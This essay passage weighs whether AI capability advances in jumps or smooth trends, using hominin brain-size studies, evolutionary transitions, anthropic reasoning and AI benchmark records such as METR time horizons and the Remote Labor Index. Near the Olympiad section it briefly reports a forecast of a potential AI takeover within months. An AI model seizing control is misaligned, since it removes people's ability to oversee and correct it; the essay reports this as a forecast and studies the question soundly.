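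Brains may be an exception. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, studied 285 skulls of hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. They separated brain growth within species from differences between species, and adjusted for body size. Because the dates, family trees and body weights were uncertain, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data. Brains grew within species, and grew faster in later species, fastest in Neanderthals. The number of times a lineage had split did not help predict its brain size.

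Tattersall and colleagues had interpreted much the same fossils differently. They think most increases in brain size came with new species, and they find no growth in East Africa between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. Part of the disagreement is over how to divide the fossils into species. On Java, average brain volume rises from 917 millilitres in the oldest group of *Homo erectus* skulls to 986 in a later group and 1,148 in the latest. If all three groups belong to one species, its brain grew steadily, but if the latest skulls belong to a new species, much of the growth came with its arrival. Püschel and colleagues tried several ways of sorting the fossils, including some that merged species, and got similar results. Tattersall suspects that there were more species than anyone has recognised.

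*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) ignores species names and groups 233 skulls by age in steps of 100,000 years. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, changed little again until 700,000, and then grew almost to the present. However, this pattern depends on the length of the steps. The growth phases look like random change with steps of 50,000 years, and the quiet phases look like random change with steps of 200,000 years. A single line through all the data shows steady growth.

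Gingerich's rates also bear on Christiano's argument. The long-term trend is about a hundredth of a millilitre per generation for a one-litre brain. Gingerich infers that brains typically changed by more than a thousand times that amount from one generation to the next, but in both directions. If every change had been an increase, 3.2 million years of growth would have taken a little over 2,000 years. That calculation ignores the drawbacks of a big brain, such as its need for food, and genetic variation would probably have run short. Even so, selection for larger brains was evidently weak or intermittent most of the time, whereas AI developers constantly push for better performance.

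In each of these readings, the leap in ability did not coincide with a leap in brain size. A relative of ours with an ape-sized brain made the first stone tools more than 2.6 million years ago, and the fossils show no later brain growth in its lineage. *Homo heidelbergensis*, around 600,000 years ago, fits expectations better because it had a larger brain as well as spears and shelters. But our own species existed by about 230,000 years ago, and Tattersall and colleagues date the use of symbols and language to only about 100,000 years ago. The average human brain has since shrunk by about 11 per cent.

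Skulls show the brain's volume but not its wiring, so a change in its organisation could have left little trace. Volume is also a poor guide to ability, since an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. The evidence for early symbols depends on objects that survived, so language may well be older than Tattersall thinks.

### How smooth growth can have abrupt effects

A simple model shows how a gradual improvement in brains might have led to a sudden change in what people could do. Suppose each generation invents one new skill and passes on a fixed share of its skills. If children learn 90 per cent of them, the group's stock of skills levels off at 10, where it loses one skill and gains one each generation. At 95 per cent it levels off at 20, and at 99 per cent at 100, so each additional percentage point adds more skills than the one before.

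Now suppose that skills also help people invent, so that each generation adds a further 2 per cent to its stock. If children pick up 97 per cent, the stock still levels off at 100. If they pick up 99 per cent, it keeps growing, eventually by about 1 per cent per generation, for as long as those conditions last. An improvement of only two percentage points in copying pushes the group past a threshold, much like the one Fermi's nuclear pile crossed.

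Even then, nobody would have noticed at the time, because growth of 1 per cent per generation takes about 70 generations, or 1,750 years, to double the stock. Getting from the first symbols to the present took perhaps 4,000 generations, though the human leap looks abrupt beside millions of years of fossils.

The same threshold could exist in AI, where a generation might be much shorter. If AI systems passed on what they had learned every week, the modeled stock of knowledge would double in about 16 months. Human evolution gives a reason to watch how well AI systems preserve and share what they learn, but a prediction of how fast AI will change would have to rest on facts about AI.

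### The major transitions

*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, ends its list of turning points in the history of life with language.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Separate molecules that copy themselves | Groups of such molecules inside compartments |
| Separate genes | Genes joined in chromosomes |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, proteins as enzymes |
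| Simple cells, such as bacteria | Complex cells with a nucleus |
| Clones | Populations that reproduce sexually |
| Single-celled organisms | Animals, plants and fungi |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies in which most members don't reproduce, such as beehives |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language |

Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) explain in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* that the list of major transitions combines two kinds of change. In one, things that used to reproduce on their own can now reproduce only as part of something larger, as the cells in your body do. In the other, life gains a new way to pass on information, such as language. AI could conceivably bring either, which is why people who expect it to transform the world sometimes call it the next major transition.

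A major transition need not be sudden, or look major when it begins. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, stress that natural selection cannot favour a change for benefits that arrive millions of years later. Genes may have joined into chromosomes because this kept genes that worked well together from being separated. Chromosomes later made large networks of genes possible, but the immediate advantage would have been enough for them to evolve. Complex cells existed for roughly a billion years before animals did. These cases support Yudkowsky's point that early versions can give little hint of what follows, though the large effects took a very long time to arrive.

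Barron and colleagues also warn against choosing transitions because they impress us. Proposed lists for the evolution of minds tend to favour whatever makes humans special. Barron and colleagues instead name five changes in how nervous systems are organised, from the loose nerve net of a jellyfish to the human brain, which can alter how it controls its own processing. But they describe the evolution of animals' abilities as mostly gradual, and others have proposed quite different lists.

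The transitions can't supply a useful base rate either. Eight in about four billion years is one every 500 million years, or a chance of about one in five million for any given century. That average doesn't account for the reason to expect a transition from AI now, which is that people are building something new.

### The hard-steps model

Some scientists think that several of these transitions were extraordinarily unlikely. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Evolution and the burning of the Sun have no obvious connection, so it would be odd if both usually took about the same time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should probably find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that the rare planets where it evolves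 in time tend to get there late.

His model assumes one or more "hard steps", each essential and very unlikely in the time available. The chance that one such step has happened by time *t* is proportional to *t*, and the chance that *n* steps have happened in sequence is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. With five steps, a planet is 32 times as likely to have completed them by the end of its habitable period as by the halfway point. On average, planets that complete all the steps do so *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the period, which is half for one step and five-sixths for five.

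Carter therefore settled on one or two steps. By later estimates, life, or at least land plants, can survive only another 1 to 1.9 billion years before the Earth becomes too hot or too short of carbon dioxide. That puts us 70 to 80 per cent of the way through the Earth's habitable period, which fits two to four steps better. In 2021 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues analysed the dates of several transitions and concluded that the expected time for these transitions to occur probably exceeds the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

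The model predicts that observers will see hard steps spaced roughly evenly, even if some were much harder than others. Suppose one step would take 100 billion years on average and the next 10 trillion. On the few planets where both happen within six billion years, each takes about two billion years on average. Observers arise only on such planets, so the dates of the hard steps are almost no evidence of how difficult each one was.

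Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, accept that the evolutionary record appears to fit the model. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

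Mills and colleagues propose instead that there may be no hard steps. Each step could have followed fairly reliably once the environment allowed it, and the environment changed slowly. Animals need oxygen, for example, and for most of the Earth's history there was little of it. A step that seems to have happened only once may also have happened several times, with all but one of the lines dying out. They say they have not refuted the older model, only offered a testable alternative.

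Whether human intelligence was a hard step matters for the argument about chimpanzees. If it was, evolution's success doesn't show that intelligence is easy to find, because we would be here to look back on that success however unlikely it had been. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that crows and octopuses became clever on branches of the tree of life that did not lead to us, so our own existence cannot explain their cleverness. This suggests that much of the evolution of intelligence was not extremely hard, but it doesn't cover the last part, which only our own line completed. Even if evolution found the design by luck, that doesn't affect Yudkowsky's other claim, that the gain from it was very large.

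### Whether a calm past is reassuring

The same reasoning might make a history without catastrophes less reassuring. No one could have a record of a catastrophe that wiped out all life, or of a warning of extinction that came true. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, and argued that counting past disasters leads people to underestimate the risk. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had argued in 2005 that if intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, any observers will find that their planet has lasted that long, even if a typical planet loses all its life every thousand years.

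In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) thinks this is a mistake. He imagines a planet where supervolcanoes erupt at an unknown rate and each eruption has some chance of ending life. Survivors will tend to have seen fewer eruptions than the true rate would produce, so the shadow is real in that sense. But their long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

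For example, suppose a planet is either calm, with a 10 per cent chance of an eruption in each period, or violent, with a 40 per cent chance. Half of all eruptions end life. After ten periods, someone is alive and finds traces of exactly one eruption.

| Evidence | Probability on a calm planet | Probability on a violent planet | Favours a calm planet by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life lasted ten periods | 60% | 11% | 5.6 to 1 |
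| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 32% | 19% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Both together | 19% | 2% | 9.6 to 1 |

Survivors on violent planets see eruptions in only a quarter of all periods, instead of 40 per cent, so their history looks calmer than it should. Someone who looks only at the middle row will therefore think that the calm record proves very little, and this is the supposed bias. The evidence from both rows is much stronger. It is exactly as strong as it would be for an observer on Mars who was never in danger and saw one non-fatal eruption on Earth.

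Some people will not count survival as evidence. If there are many planets, some will have survivors even if nearly all planets are violent, so a person who knows only that they are among the survivors might use just the middle row. Thomas compares this with a woman who catches only large fish. If her net has big holes, she can't learn anything about small fish from her catch, unless somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. In that case, the net's existence is also evidence. Thomas's Martian example is harder to answer. If survival did not count, people on Earth and Mars would have to disagree about the same volcanoes after studying the same rocks.

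If Thomas is right, the long survival of our species is good evidence against large natural risks. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, the probability of lasting 230,000 years would have been about one in ten billion. With a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would have been about 10 per cent, so a risk of that size or lower is quite compatible with our history.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the anthropic shadow but thinks that, in most plausible cases, it still leaves the Earth millions of habitable years. He worries that we may live on a lucky planet where a catastrophe is long overdue, so that a small human action, such as a little extra warming, could set it off. That argument depends on the shadow, which Thomas rejects. Turchin's worry that people may trigger something new does not, because even an unbiased record of natural disasters is poor evidence about things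 that never happened before humans did them, such as advanced AI.

### Humans and AI as one organism

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that a person and an AI device could undergo a major transition and become a single unit of natural selection. Natural selection needs variation, differences in reproductive success, and offspring that resemble their parents, and people already have all three. If each child received a copy of the algorithms that a parent's device had learned, and those algorithms affected how many children people had, selection would act on the person and device together. A law requiring everyone to carry such a device would be enough to start the process.

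Rainey supports the idea with an experiment in which outside rules made two bacterial strains evolve as a unit. The researchers mixed a red and a green strain in 60 small wells. Every two days they kept the half of the wells with the most even mixture and used each one to start two new wells. Both strains survived under this selection, but when the researchers chose wells at random, the green strain had taken over completely after 35 rounds because it grew faster.

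Rainey calls such a transition between humans and AI "imminently realizable" but gives no dates. It could start quickly, since a parliament can pass a law in a day and some parents already give their old phones to their children. But natural selection among people works through births and deaths. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in about ten weeks, while 35 human generations would take nearly 900 years. AI devices could adapt much faster, and people might come to depend on them within a lifetime, but this would happen through learning and habit, without genetic change in humans.

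Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg returned to the idea in a 2025 paper that Shi discusses, comparing the growing ties between people and AI with the origins of chromosomes, complex cells and many-celled bodies. Shi also asks whether the combination would think as one, and describes five levels of integration. At the lowest, people use AI as a tool they could put down without changing how they think. At the highest, a person and an AI would maintain and revise shared memories of events over time, which Shi says nobody has established.

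Biologists disagree on whether humans have already been through a transition of this kind. The collection that Carmel and colleagues introduce includes proposals that it happened when bands of early humans formed tribes, more than half a million years ago, or when people took up farming. Rainey places it in the future. In the collection's final paper, Daniel McShea gives four reasons to think that no such transition has happened, is under way or will come soon.

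## What the record of AI itself shows

Developers publish test scores for every important AI model, often within days of its release. If AI has advanced in jumps, these scores should show it more directly than fossils or castles can.

### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts looked at two older AI trends, one of them in chess. It used the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best program from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The largest, in 2008, was equal to about four years.

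The other trend was in image recognition. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, an annual competition to label photographs, and many researchers date the present AI boom from that win. The best error rate had fallen from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to about 16. At 2.4 points a year, that gain would have taken nearly four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. Two years of earlier results are weak evidence of a trend, but AlexNet hardly counts as a jump in the error rate, even though it redirected the whole field.

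### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known chart of recent AI progress. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model, fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR calls this length the model's "time horizon", and stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works on them.

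*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, estimated that the best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The shorter doubling time raises annual growth in the horizon from a little over threefold to about tenfold.

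Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings. At the old rate, those would have taken 33 months, but they took about 20, so the best models are roughly 13 months ahead of the 2025 trend. The comparison is rough because the newer tasks are longer and harder. The lead built up over many releases, so it is a change in growth rate rather than a jump.

The time horizons of individual models are harder to estimate. Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. That range covers nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the new rate, so a model that seems to leap ahead may not have done so.

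The doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, though a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is double what it should be, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. A bias that varies with task difficulty would distort the doubling time more. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the newest models' horizons would be too short, and the true doubling time would be even shorter than estimated.

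### Five points on an index

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had calculated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

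Five points at 14 a year is a little over four months of progress, and less once we subtract the time since the previous record, as AI Impacts does. To count as even a moderate discontinuity, which is a jump of ten years' progress, a model would have to gain 140 points at once. The trend had added only about 30 points in two years.

On METR's measure, the same ten-year standard is almost absurdly high. At a doubling every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, which would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that need 70 years of one person's full-time work. Even a field that permanently doubled its speed would need ten years to get ten years ahead of its earlier trend.

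AI Impacts' measure is suited to judging whether one step broke with the past, but not how much time people have to react. For that, it makes more sense to compare a jump with the speed of whoever must respond. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and legislatures need years. A jump equal to one year of progress at the present rate would take the time horizon from 27 hours to 270, or from three and a half working days to nearly seven working weeks. Many employers and regulators would find that abrupt, but AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity.

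There is also no scale on which one more point always means the same gain in AI ability, the way one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming (Lewis 2026, *General capability*). Expressing gains in years hides this problem without removing it, because the trend used for the conversion comes from the same uneven scale.

OpenAI recently published a measure that does show a leap. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi interprets the graph as showing that OpenAI's models barely improved on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved hugely by GPT-6.2. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Even if the leap is real, AI Impacts' method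 would subtract the flat years, so much of the leap would count as catching up. AI was also improving fast throughout the flat years, thanks to better methods of later training, so the lack of progress on this measure did not mean that the field had stalled.

### A jump or a faster trend

The strongest evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks and published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from the use of AI.

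Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". METR itself warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warns that progress in the comparison years may have been unusually slow.

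It is also unclear whether the points on the graph reflect a jump or a faster trend. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, a large model from the spring of 2026, followed by a return to the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern. dprkay (2026) replotted the figures in *dprkay's Shortform* and preferred a combination of the two, with a substantial jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

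A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. If it jumps by 8 points and then goes on as before, it has gained 15.5 points after six months. If its rate doubles instead, it has gained 15. After a year the gains are 23 and 30, and after two years 38 and 60. Someone who had to plan at six months could not easily tell which case they were in.

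However, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress by October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

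Google's leaders sounded less restrained. therandomarchivist notes in *2027* that the co-founder Sergey Brin said in the same month that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, was calling it a major factor in recent gains. Remarks like these are much weaker evidence than an index. The two companies may differ in how much of their research they have handed to AI, in which case Anthropic's pace does not show how fast the whole field is moving.

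### Pass marks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only a little earlier.

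A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, with a doubling at the end, can look like a leap even if quality improved steadily, because the index has a pass mark and counts work that just misses it the same as useless work. Suppose the quality of an agent's work follows a bell curve across projects, and the average improves by 0.6 standard deviations with each generation. If 2.5 per cent of the first generation's work passes, the next five generations will pass 9, 22, 44, 67 and 85 per cent of the time. The pass rate rises quickly in the middle and more slowly at either end, although average quality improves by the same amount each time.

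On the same assumption, moving from 21 to 41 per cent equals five or six months of progress at the previous year's pace. That is close to the four months on Epoch AI's index, so a doubled score on one test and a rise of 3 per cent on another may reflect much the same step. A business customer would care more about the doubling, because a person has to redo work that fails, which makes the number of projects that pass more important than the average quality of those that don't.

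Inside the companies, AI does worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four figures gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October horizon is less than a tenth of 27 hours, and the horizon doubled about every five months instead of every 3.6. The fit is crude because it uses only four figures, and the March estimate is shorter than any of the tasks.

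In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between company data and benchmarks is a reason to distrust forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He is right that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, since the tasks have to be scored automatically. But a horizon that starts ten times lower and doubles every five months reaches the same point only about seventeen months later. The length of the delay depends on whether the slower doubling lasts.

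### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their general views would lead to different forecasts. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved all but the last and hardest of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

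Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. If you had thought the two equally good forecasters of AI, you should now be about 67 per cent confident in Yudkowsky and 33 per cent in Christiano. This evidence is real but weak, like a single toss of heads as evidence that a coin has two heads. Ten such results would favour Yudkowsky by about a thousand to one. Somebody who had given gold an even chance would have beaten Yudkowsky by more than Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

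The gold-medal result is even weaker evidence about jumps. Christiano underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, but a fast, continuous trend would have led to gold just as a sudden jump would. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems had already scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for three. The result therefore favoured Yudkowsky's numerical forecast, but the path to it looks more like the continuous progress Christiano expected.

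The effects were no more abrupt. Years earlier, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win gold would simply be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark. In a later conversation between them (Patel, *Grant Sanderson*), Patel admits that Sanderson was right and that there was no "aha" moment.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that by November 2026 Christiano, despite his belief in continuity, expected very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months, and wanted developers to pause. Kokotajlo, who had already forecast an early intelligence explosion, had put the chance of an acceleration like the one METR reported at only about 4 per cent.

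### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now uses AI's progress in mathematics to predict its progress in AI research, a far closer comparison than apes or cannon. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and solved almost no high school contest problems in 2024. They won Olympiad gold in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

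Ord objects that AI has learned to prove things, but that there is very little evidence so far that it can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand, and a proof is often only a means to that, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model and will use one that nobody understands. He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A researcher friend of his argues that people could have invented it two years earlier by combining ideas already in circulation, and AI is now good at finding such combinations in mathematics.

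Patel's facts easily pass the five-part test of a precedent, but his choice of case does less well. He picked mathematics because AI has advanced faster there than anywhere else, so this case can show what is possible in a field but not what is usual. The reason mathematics leads is fairly clear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers train models by rewarding success, which works best in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers.

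That cause applies only partly to AI research. A computer can check a proof in seconds or minutes, while testing a training recipe may take days on thousands of expensive chips. Some research has no automatic test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. However, a better recipe, unlike a proof, improves the next model, so success in AI research could lead to further success.

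The evidence from fields with automatic checks is also mixed. Coding has such checks and has seen enormous gains, but people still steer or contribute to most code changes at Google. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring a training run and 25 per cent of tasks in writing code to serve models to users. Chess programs have had unambiguous feedback for decades, and their ratings rose without a large jump. Automatic checks seem to make fast progress possible without guaranteeing that AI can take over a whole job.

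In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI systems that are good at AI research would lead to a "software-only singularity", in which better AI keeps finding better methods on a fixed stock of chips until years of progress fit into months. He gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo, on the same programme, puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

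Their disagreement is about chips as much as intelligence. If a company has enough chips to run a hundred large experiments a month, a million AI researchers can't run more than that. They can only choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones, and nobody knows how much they could gain that way. Mathematics had no comparable limit, since checking a thousand attempted proofs takes very little computing power.

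If Erdil is right, the speed-up at Anthropic should level off unless the company's stock of chips grows faster than before, whereas if Patel is right, it should climb well past a factor of two, perhaps within a year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the likely obstacles several times during its eleven weeks at the company, and said it was not confident.
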